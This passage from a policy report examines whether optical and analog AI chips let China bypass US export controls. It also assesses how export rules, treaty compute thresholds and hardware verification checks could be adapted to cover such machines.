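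US rules cover the fastest stand-alone converters, but a designer can build slower ones into the electronic chip that accompanies the array. The rest of that chip can be a bigger obstacle. Lightmatter's processor contains 50 billion transistors, and the foundry presumption would apply if a Chinese firm ordered something similar from a leading foreign foundry. In China, the foundry SMIC reached 7 nanometres in 2022 by exposing each layer several times with older machines, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Huawei's digital AI chips also need that capacity.

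The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data very quickly. The United States controls HBM separately, whatever kind of processor it serves. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume by late November 2026, although Huawei was shipping its own from a source it had not named. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective customers for its Ascend 960DT chip to bring their own HBM. Huawei researchers plan to present a custom design in February with twice as many data lines as the latest standard, HBM4. The design would still have to reach mass production.

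| Part | US export control | Supply in China |
|---|---|---|
| Optical or analog arrays | uncertain, as the wording of 3A090 is unclear | possible on older processes |
| Lasers, modulators, detectors | a few fast types | mass production for data links |
| Converters | the fastest stand-alone types | probably adequate at 8 bits and moderate speed |
| Digital support chips | yes, if advanced | easy on older processes, limited at 7 nanometres |
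| High-bandwidth memory | yes | no volume production by a known Chinese maker |
| Packaging | indirectly, through the foundry presumption | available, but large optical packages are difficult |
| Software for running models | not the main obstacle | immature for optical chips |
| Digital chips for training | yes | domestic accelerators, in limited numbers |

A country that switched to analog or optical chips for inference would still need GPUs or similar chips for training (last row).

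### Can light reduce the need for memory?

The memory speed that a machine needs depends on how often it uses each weight before loading the next:

bytes per second = MACs per second × bytes per weight ÷ uses per load

An H100 at its 8-bit peak performs about 10¹⁵ MACs per second. A machine of the same speed, with weights of one byte each, would need:

| Uses of each weight per load | Memory speed needed, terabytes per second |
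|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 |

The H100's own memory delivers a little over 3 terabytes per second. The formula doesn't depend on how the machine multiplies, so an optical processor that has to load its weights needs as much memory traffic as an electronic one. As with the Neurophos design, a machine can use each weight thousands of times per load in training, but only a few times when it serves few users. Ordinary memory might therefore be fast enough for the weights in training, though training has other data to store. Optical chips are better suited to inference than to training, and inference is also where they most need fast memory.

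Analog chips that keep the weights in their own memory cells avoid this problem, so they are the more plausible way to do without HBM. Storing a trillion parameters would take about 56,000 of IBM's speech chips. A country with spare capacity in older factories might accept a high chip count if it could make the arrays much denser. It would still need fast memory for attention.

### The Shanghai laboratory

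China's interest in light-based chips predates the chip controls. All About Industries reports that photonics has been a national priority since 2015. In 2022, the national programme for information photonics offered 359 million yuan (about $51 million at 7 yuan to the dollar) for 27 research tasks, according to a call for proposals reproduced by 中国科学技术大学苏州高等研究院 (the Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China). Optical computing and storage was only one of three fields that shared the money. One company, Lightelligence, spent more than that on research and development in 2025, at 479 million yuan, according to its listing document at HKEX.

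Local governments and investors have since provided more support for photonic chips. Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened a pilot factory for them in Wuxi in 2024. In April 2026, Lightelligence raised 2.53 billion Hong Kong dollars (about $320 million) by listing its shares, according to TrendForce's *World’s First AI Silicon Photonics Chip Listed Company Officially Goes Public* (2026).

On 10 June 2026 the university and Lightelligence launched the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems. In *上海启动全国首个光计算重点实验室* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 上观新闻, the laboratory's director, the photonics professor Zou Weiwen, claimed that optical computing could in theory improve speed, bandwidth and energy efficiency by two to four orders of magnitude, and that optical chips made at 40 nanometres could match electronic ones made below 7 nanometres.

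Zou also named two obstacles. The first is that loss, scale and precision conflict in large arrays. The second is that optical chips lack a mature software library of operators, the standard building blocks from which developers assemble a model, so the hardware is badly scheduled too much of the time. By 2035 the laboratory wants chips with an integration scale on the order of 100,000 (presumably optical components), a complete set of software and a market for optical computing worth more than 20 billion yuan.

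Participants at an industry meeting the same afternoon made more modest claims. 电子产品世界's *曦智共建：上海市集成光计算芯片与系统重点实验室启动* (2026), from a Chinese electronics magazine, reports that they called conversion between light and electricity the main bottleneck and said production volumes were too small to persuade foundries to improve their processes. They advised against simply building larger arrays, recommended niches where optical chips could offer three to five times better value for money, and asked the government to subsidise buyers. Three to five times is far below the theoretical gain of 100 to 10,000 times that Zou gave, and people trying to sell the chips have more reason to give an accurate figure.

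Two more laboratories followed in September. *上海启动神经形态光计算与边缘智能重点实验室* (喻, 2026) describes one in Shanghai for neuromorphic optical computing, aimed at factories, transport and communications. *高速光互联与计算技术北京市重点实验室落地北京经开区* (东方财富网, 2026) describes the other, in Beijing, which covers both optical links and optical computing. Neither description mentions training large models.

### Sales and production volumes

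Lightelligence's accounts are the best available measure of how much optical computing anyone buys. *曦智科技上市后首份财报*, in the financial daily Securities Times (证券时报), reports that the company's optical computing business had revenue of 19.08 million yuan (about $2.7 million) in the first half of 2026. That was about four times as much as a year earlier. The company's products for linking chips brought in more than three times as much as its optical computing business.

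| Product | Period | Sales or volume |
|---|---|---|
| Lightelligence, optical computing | first half of 2026 | about $2.7 million |
| Lightelligence, optical links | first half of 2026 | about $8.7 million |
| Extropic, probabilistic test systems | to late 2026 | dozens of units |
| Neurophos, optical processors | to 2026 | none shipped |
| Biren, digital AI chips | first half of 2026 | $183.9 million |
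| Huawei Ascend, digital AI chips | 2024 and 2025 | 1.9 million chips, projected |

The figure for Biren, a Chinese maker of digital accelerators, comes from *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026), an article on a small news site. Even if that figure is double the true one, Biren sold over 30 times as much as Lightelligence's optical computing business. Biren is also not the market leader. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate China's market for AI servers.

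CSIS, the source of the Huawei projection in the table, put China's total at about 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, including modified Nvidia chips, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. Lightelligence does not give comparable unit numbers, but its next chip, PACE 3, can be roughly compared with an H100. PACE 3 has a 256 × 256 array and would perform about 131 trillion operations per second if it ran at 1 GHz, as the first PACE did. About 15 PACE 3 chips would match one H100 at its 8-bit peak, so matching a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 1.5 million.

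The laboratory's target for 2035 is less far-fetched than these numbers make it seem. If Lightelligence's current sales were the whole market, the market would have to double every year to reach 20 billion yuan, and the company's sales are currently growing faster than that. Small markets often grow this quickly for a while. Lightelligence's own forecast, in its HKEX listing document, is cautious. The company expects optical and electronic computing to coexist on a large scale only after about 2035.

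### More digital chips or alternative ones?

For the next few years, a government short of advanced chips would probably gain more from making extra digital ones than from non-classical hardware. A 7-nanometre accelerator from SMIC is less efficient than Nvidia's best, but it can both train and run models, and developers already have software for it. The potential gain is also larger. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group estimated how far the United States would lead Chinese firms in computing power in 2030 if Washington strictly enforced its controls. The lead would be 17-fold if China expanded its chip production slowly and fivefold if it did so successfully. Success with ordinary chips would therefore improve China's relative position more than threefold.

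Alternative chips would help China more if its main shortage is of 7-nanometre wafers. Optical and analog arrays could be made in older factories that cannot make competitive digital accelerators, so they would add to China's total computing power without taking wafers from Huawei. If the shortage is mainly of HBM, as Huawei's request to its customers suggests, extra arrays that load their weights from memory would need the same HBM stacks as Ascend chips. Faster multiplication also does little to relieve limits on memory, data throughput or the links between chips. Lightelligence's founder, Shen Yichen, told the laboratory's launch meeting that these can limit real AI inference more than computation itself does.

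Photonics may help China sooner by connecting digital chips than by replacing them. Lightelligence claims that its optical switching system raises the utilisation of a GPU cluster by more than 50%, enough for 1,000 GPUs to do the work of 1,500. If these were H100s, matching the extra 500 would take about 7,500 optical processors the size of PACE 3. The company has installed its optical links in three clusters of about a thousand GPUs each. It says in its listing document that large-scale optical computing needs a more mature industry, and that it invested in links because they would bring in money sooner.

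### Do export controls encourage alternatives?

Opponents of tighter controls argue that such controls push China towards technologies the United States cannot restrict. Rhodium Group attributes to Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang the general argument that tighter controls speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American computing power. CSIS makes a version that applies more directly to unusual hardware. It expects China to invest where controls are weak or absent, and gives neuromorphic chips as one example. It also notes that China came to dominate electric cars without first mastering the combustion engine.

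Western coverage of the Shanghai laboratory, such as Stan's *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (2026), presented it as a strategic route around the controls. Jiang's *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* (2026), written for a Hong Kong newspaper, presented it in much the same way. The Chinese reports of the launch mostly discuss AI's demand for computing power and the limits of shrinking transistors.

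The chip controls of October 2022 have probably added money and urgency to Chinese photonics work that would have gone on anyway. China made photonics a priority in 2015, Lightelligence was founded in 2017 and the national photonics programme began in 2021. All About Industries says the pace has picked up since the controls tightened. But American companies such as Lightmatter and Neurophos, whose access to chips the controls do not limit, have worked on the same kinds of chip because power is expensive and transistors are getting harder to shrink. It is hard to tell from the public figures how much the controls added.

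The opposing argument is that the controls still work even if China pursues the alternatives, because optical and analog machines need memory and digital logic that China struggles to obtain. The evidence on HBM and on training supports this for now. The argument would be weaker if Huawei's memory design reached mass production, although Ascend chips would benefit from that at least as much as optical ones. It also applies less to analog chips that store all of a model's weights on the chip.

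Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will advance. Rhodium Group describes American supporters of strict controls as believing that AI systems may soon build their own successors, which could give the leading country a decisive advantage within months. If they are right, encouraging a technology that its own makers expect to matter after 2035 does the United States very little harm. If AI instead develops over decades, a Chinese industry that needs neither EUV machines nor HBM would be a serious disadvantage to weigh against a few years' lead.

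### Signs of a supply gap

The clearest sign would be a frontier-scale training run that did most of its operations on non-digital hardware. The largest language model trained with the help of light took about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the European threshold is nearly 700 million times higher. Long before a frontier-scale run, someone would have to train a model of a few billion parameters from scratch on these chips and get results close to those of a GPU.

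Orders would probably give an earlier warning for inference. If a Chinese cloud company bought hundreds of thousands of optical or analog processors, it would be relying on them, whereas present sales are consistent with trials. A foundry setting aside a production line for them would be a similar sign, since the industry currently complains that foundries have no reason to do so. The next product to watch is PACE 3, which Lightelligence intends for wider commercial use. The company has sent both the optical and electronic designs to the factory and has received the optical chips. The useful test would be running a large language model on complete PACE 3 systems, with memory and host computers included in the measurements. Whether those systems needed HBM would matter a great deal.

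Lightelligence's total revenue could grow tenfold through optical links alone. That growth would mean that China was connecting more digital chips, but it could easily be misread as progress in optical computing.

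## How the rules could count and check other hardware

A rule that covers optical or analog machines does little good if officials can't check who owns them and what they run. Researchers have designed most checks for GPUs. In the taxonomy of April 2026, Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware, from cloud records to remote off-switches, but notes that the taxonomy does not systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) covers only AI accelerators and leaves out even consumer GPUs. Each check depends on particular features of the hardware, so researchers can still work out which ones would carry over.

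To compare them, suppose a developer trains the trillion-parameter model from earlier on a hybrid optical system, unlike anything yet built. The run takes three months and 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, 95% of them done with light. The system has 1,900 H100s and about 3,600 optical processors, each as fast as ten H100s, so its total capacity equals about 38,000 H100s. The optical processors use a tenth of a GPU's energy per operation.

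### Which checks would still work

| Check | What it relies on | Analog and optical machines | Quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | few factories | weaker for chips from older factories | easy while machines are few |
| Cloud records | provider logs machine type and hours | works if officials can convert hours into operations | shows hours, but not useful work |
| Location check | digital processor with a secret key | locates the controller | locates the controller |
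| On-chip metering | countable operations | possible at the converters | counts gates, which say little about AI |
| Power monitoring | high power use | weaker as efficiency improves | says little about the calculation |
| Physical inspection | access to the site | works | works |

A registry assigns each chip an identity at the factory and tracks it until it is destroyed. Ansari considers this manageable because fewer than two dozen factories made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Optical and analog arrays can be made in older factories, which are far more numerous, so officials might have to register complete machines instead.

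Trusted servers check a chip's location by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. An optical system could answer through its digital controller, but the check would locate only the controller. The owner could move the optical part elsewhere and connect it to another controller, unless the maker had sealed the two together.

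On-chip metering could work on optical hardware by counting inputs. A light beam executes no instructions to count, but the converters handle every input electronically. A 64 × 64 array performs 4,096 MACs each time it receives a new set of 64 inputs, so a meter could count the sets and multiply by 4,096. The meter would need a secure digital circuit next to the converters. Ansari finds that on-chip metering still requires research even for GPUs, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for widespread use.

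The hybrid system would weaken power monitoring more than the other checks. Koopmanschap and Barten put the draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts, so a GPU cluster for the example would need about 38 megawatts, while the hybrid system would need about 5.5. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, because their cooling equipment is unusual for buildings of that size. In one test, an image classifier found every site above that level but missed the four smaller ones in its sample, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The hybrid system's draw falls between those two groups. If inspectors found it and converted its electricity use into operations as they would for GPUs, their estimate would be about seven times too low.

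Some checks hardly depend on the type of hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies) and would work for a quantum computer as well as for a GPU cluster. The other three are security features in the chips, taps on the data passing between chips, and external sensors such as power meters.

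Inspectors using external sensors compare the work an operator declares with the work the readings suggest, and rerun samples of the declared work. To check a training run, they would load a saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of training and compare the resulting weights with the operator's. On digital chips, the two sets of weights should nearly match. On an analog or optical machine, noise would make them differ even if the operator was honest, so inspectors would have to accept larger differences, which would give a dishonest operator more room to cheat. Repeating many stretches should help, because random errors tend to cancel out, while a false declaration would shift the results in a consistent direction.

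### Draft treaties that count in H100s

Some proposed treaties express computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The most detailed, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 15,824.

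Their definitions suit novel hardware better than the US export entry does. The TPP formula doesn't require a chip to be digital. A FLOP is a mathematical operation in whatever format the machine uses, or its 16-bit equivalent if that gives a higher count. A training run includes any search or learning method that optimises a model's parameters, so training without a backward pass would also count.

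Scher and colleagues treat AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", which are made with processes of 28 nanometres or finer. Peking University's 40-nanometre analog chip would fall outside that definition. Scher and colleagues' commentary says any cluster above the limit needs monitoring if its owner could configure it for AI, but an owner could cite the definition to argue that a cluster of such chips is exempt.

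The rules would still cover the hybrid system in the example. Its 1,900 H100s alone are over 100 times the limit, and its digital operations, about 6 × 10²⁴, exceed the ban's threshold even without counting the optical operations. A trillion 16-bit parameters also take up 2,000 gigabytes, more than the separate limit of 1,280 gigabytes on accelerator memory.

A smaller machine could be a problem. With the same 5% digital share, 16 H100s could support a system equivalent to 320 H100s. If the optical chips came from older factories and inspectors did not count them, the system could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months. The agreement's technical body could immediately lower the cluster limit for 30 days, but changing the definition of an AI chip would require the ordinary procedure, in which the United States and China each have a veto. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes an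 agency that can lower a computation limit as algorithms improve. Lowering the limit helps when computation becomes more effective, but it does not solve the problem of officials leaving some computation out of the count.

Inspectors would prefer to ignore machines that cannot train large models. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), chips that run models well but train them badly would help, but current inference chips are not limited enough. Phase-change analog chips come closer to this, because their memory cells are slow to rewrite and wear out. A treaty that limits only training could treat them leniently, although they could still generate training data.

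### Putting analog units back into the export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security could delete "digital" from entry 3A090 and restore its list of analog, optical and spiking units, with a fixed bit length for each. With the 2022 factor of 8, an optical processor that performs 10,000 trillion operations per second would score 80,000, nearly 17 times the limit. Exporters would therefore need a licence to ship such processors to any destination that 3A090 covers.

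The factor is arbitrary, since an optical chip's real precision might be 4 bits or 12. But an error of that size only matters for chips near the limit, and a fixed factor stops makers from halving a chip's score just by fitting 4-bit converters.

The definition of a computing unit is a bigger worry, because in 2022 it included almost anything with inputs, outputs and perhaps adjustable weights. An integrated optical switch with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, which could route data in a data centre, in effect multiplies each signal by 0 or 1. Counted literally, at 100 billion symbols per second, it would score about 105,000, higher than the optical processor, although it only passes data along. The agency could avoid this by covering only units that add several inputs together with graded weights.

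This repair applies to exports alone and would not change the training thresholds.

### Counting the mathematics

Lawmakers could base training thresholds on the number of additions and multiplications in the mathematical description of the training procedure, whatever device carries them out. This would write the European Commission's architecture-based estimate into law. All of the example's operations would then count, putting it above both the Californian and the European thresholds. The rule would not cover any ordinary equipment, because it applies to models, and a model trained on GPUs would keep its current count.

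Some machines don't fit a standard description. Microsoft's optical computer repeats a calculation until the result settles, so its total operation count depends on the number of repetitions. A developer could describe the same process in two ways and report the smaller count. Lawmakers could require developers to include every repetition and report the higher of two defensible counts.

Officials should not use whichever is higher, the mathematical count or the device's own count, although the definition that Scher and colleagues propose can be read that way. Extropic's Z1 chip performs 512 weighted additions to do the work of four multiply-accumulates (MACs), or eight operations. If officials counted the additions, a run on Z1 would reach 10²² operations after doing only about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations of useful mathematics. For trainable quantum circuits, neither count means much, and a threshold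 in operations is probably the wrong tool.

### Measuring against a reference GPU

Officials could also compare processors' speeds instead of counting operations. A laboratory would run the same training job on a new processor and on an H100, and the ratio of the two times would be the new processor's rating. In the example, each optical processor would get a rating of ten, and the whole run would be equivalent to about 38,000 H100s running for three months, well above the thresholds.

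However, the rating depends on the job. NorthPole's lead over an H100 shrinks when the GPU serves many users at once, and PACE beats GPUs on some optimisation problems but is far slower at large matrix multiplications. A quantum processor that draws samples no supercomputer can match would get an extremely high rating for that job but still be unable to train a language model.

A fair test would run only neural networks, rate training and inference separately, try several batch sizes and keep the best result. Using only neural networks would leave out optimisation machines and most quantum computers. Makers could still limit performance in software and unlock it after the test. Officials also can't test a chip that doesn't exist yet, so they would still need to use advertised peak performance as a first screen.

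### Energy and latency per token

Kashif and colleagues want regulators to look at energy and latency instead of FLOP. They argue that measuring both per token shows efficiency gains that don't appear in FLOP figures. They would require makers of accelerators for small devices to publish the energy used per output on a standard benchmark.

That is true, but the thresholds are not meant to measure efficiency. Low energy use per token may only mean that the model is tiny, as Extropic's language models are. A rule for machines that use little energy per token would cover phones and hearing aids but miss frontier models running on GPUs. A rule for machines that use a lot would favour the optical system over a GPU cluster training the same model.

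Published energy figures would be more useful for checking declarations. Over three months, the system in the example uses about 4.3 × 10¹³ joules. If tests showed that it needs 2.1 joules for each training token, inspectors could divide the total by this figure to estimate that the developer had used about 2 × 10¹³ tokens. They could then calculate the number of operations from the token and parameter counts. The figures would therefore make up for much of what power monitoring loses on efficient hardware, if the benchmark resembles the real run.

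Kashif and colleagues also propose a measure for chips that keep learning while in use, called the weight-change ratio. It is the share of a chip's weights, or connection strengths, that changed during a given period. If 20,000 of a million weights change between two checks, the ratio is 2%. A low and steady ratio suggests a mostly frozen model, and a sudden jump could mean new learning or tampering. The measure depends on the chip reporting its changes accurately, and it doesn't show what the model has learned.

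### Spending, parameters and tested ability

Some triggers don't count operations. A spending limit, such as the $100 million in New York's original law, would miss the example run. Even on GPUs, the run would cost about $84 million, at $7 million per 10²⁵ operations. If the optical operations cost a tenth as much, the total would be about $12 million.

The two-trillion-parameter limit in China's draft would miss it too. Halving the limit would catch the model, but it would also catch recommendation systems that keep a trillion numbers in lookup tables and use only a few at a time. The lower limit would still miss smaller models that developers train for longer.

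Capability tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, and they work the same way for any hardware. They would catch the hybrid-trained model if it did well enough. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit training by capability, but they note that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A capability test therefore can't trigger duties during training. It works better as a backstop, like the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold.

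### A duty to notify

Lawmakers could also require developers to tell a regulator before they start a large training run on any hardware. Sastry and colleagues explore several policies, including mandatory reporting of training compute by developers and cloud providers. Scher and colleagues would go much further, requiring developers to hand over all training code and data and wait for written approval from inspectors. A domestic law could require only a one-page notice stating the hardware type, training method, number of parameters and tokens, and expected power use.

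Defining "large" brings back the counting problem, though using several alternative measures makes it less serious. The duty could apply to runs above 10²⁵ operations by the mathematical count or, where the hardware has no agreed count, to runs that draw more than one megawatt for a month. The hybrid run would meet both tests. If the power test also applied to GPUs, it would cover runs of about 10²⁴ operations and burden many ordinary developers. Unless the power test were restricted to AI training, it would also cover weather simulations.

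A dishonest developer might not report. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' compute figures without an independent technical check, and notification would not change that. But it would give the regulator an easier case to prove. A court would decide whether the developer had reported a run that used 5.5 megawatts for three months, rather than whether a beam of light performs floating-point operations. Employees would know whether such a run had taken place and been reported, so protecting whistleblowers would make the duty much stronger.

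### Before or after the first product

The argument for waiting is that nobody knows what a successful machine will look like. The 2022 export entry listed spintronic and magnonic devices that were not used in commercial AI, and the agency dropped the list a year later. Detailed rules could also burden small companies with sales of a few million dollars. Sastry and colleagues recommend safeguards that include leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone and periodically revisiting which technologies to control.

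But delay causes different problems for different repairs. If regulators want secure meters in optical processors, they have to ask for them while engineers are still designing the first products, and Neurophos plans its first systems for around 2028. Rewording a training threshold requires no new hardware, and doing it today would burden almost nobody, because no developer trains large models on the machines that the new wording would newly cover. Once companies have sold such machines, they and their customers will have reasons to resist the change.

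Lawmakers could therefore adopt the mathematical count and the duty to notify now. The export entry also needs attention soon, because it is already unclear how its wording applies to existing chips. A narrower definition of a computing unit would limit the harm from a wrong guess. Benchmark ratings and energy figures can wait until there is a machine to measure. If the agency brings back a conversion factor in the meantime, it could set the factor to expire after three years unless renewed, so that officials have to check it against real chips.
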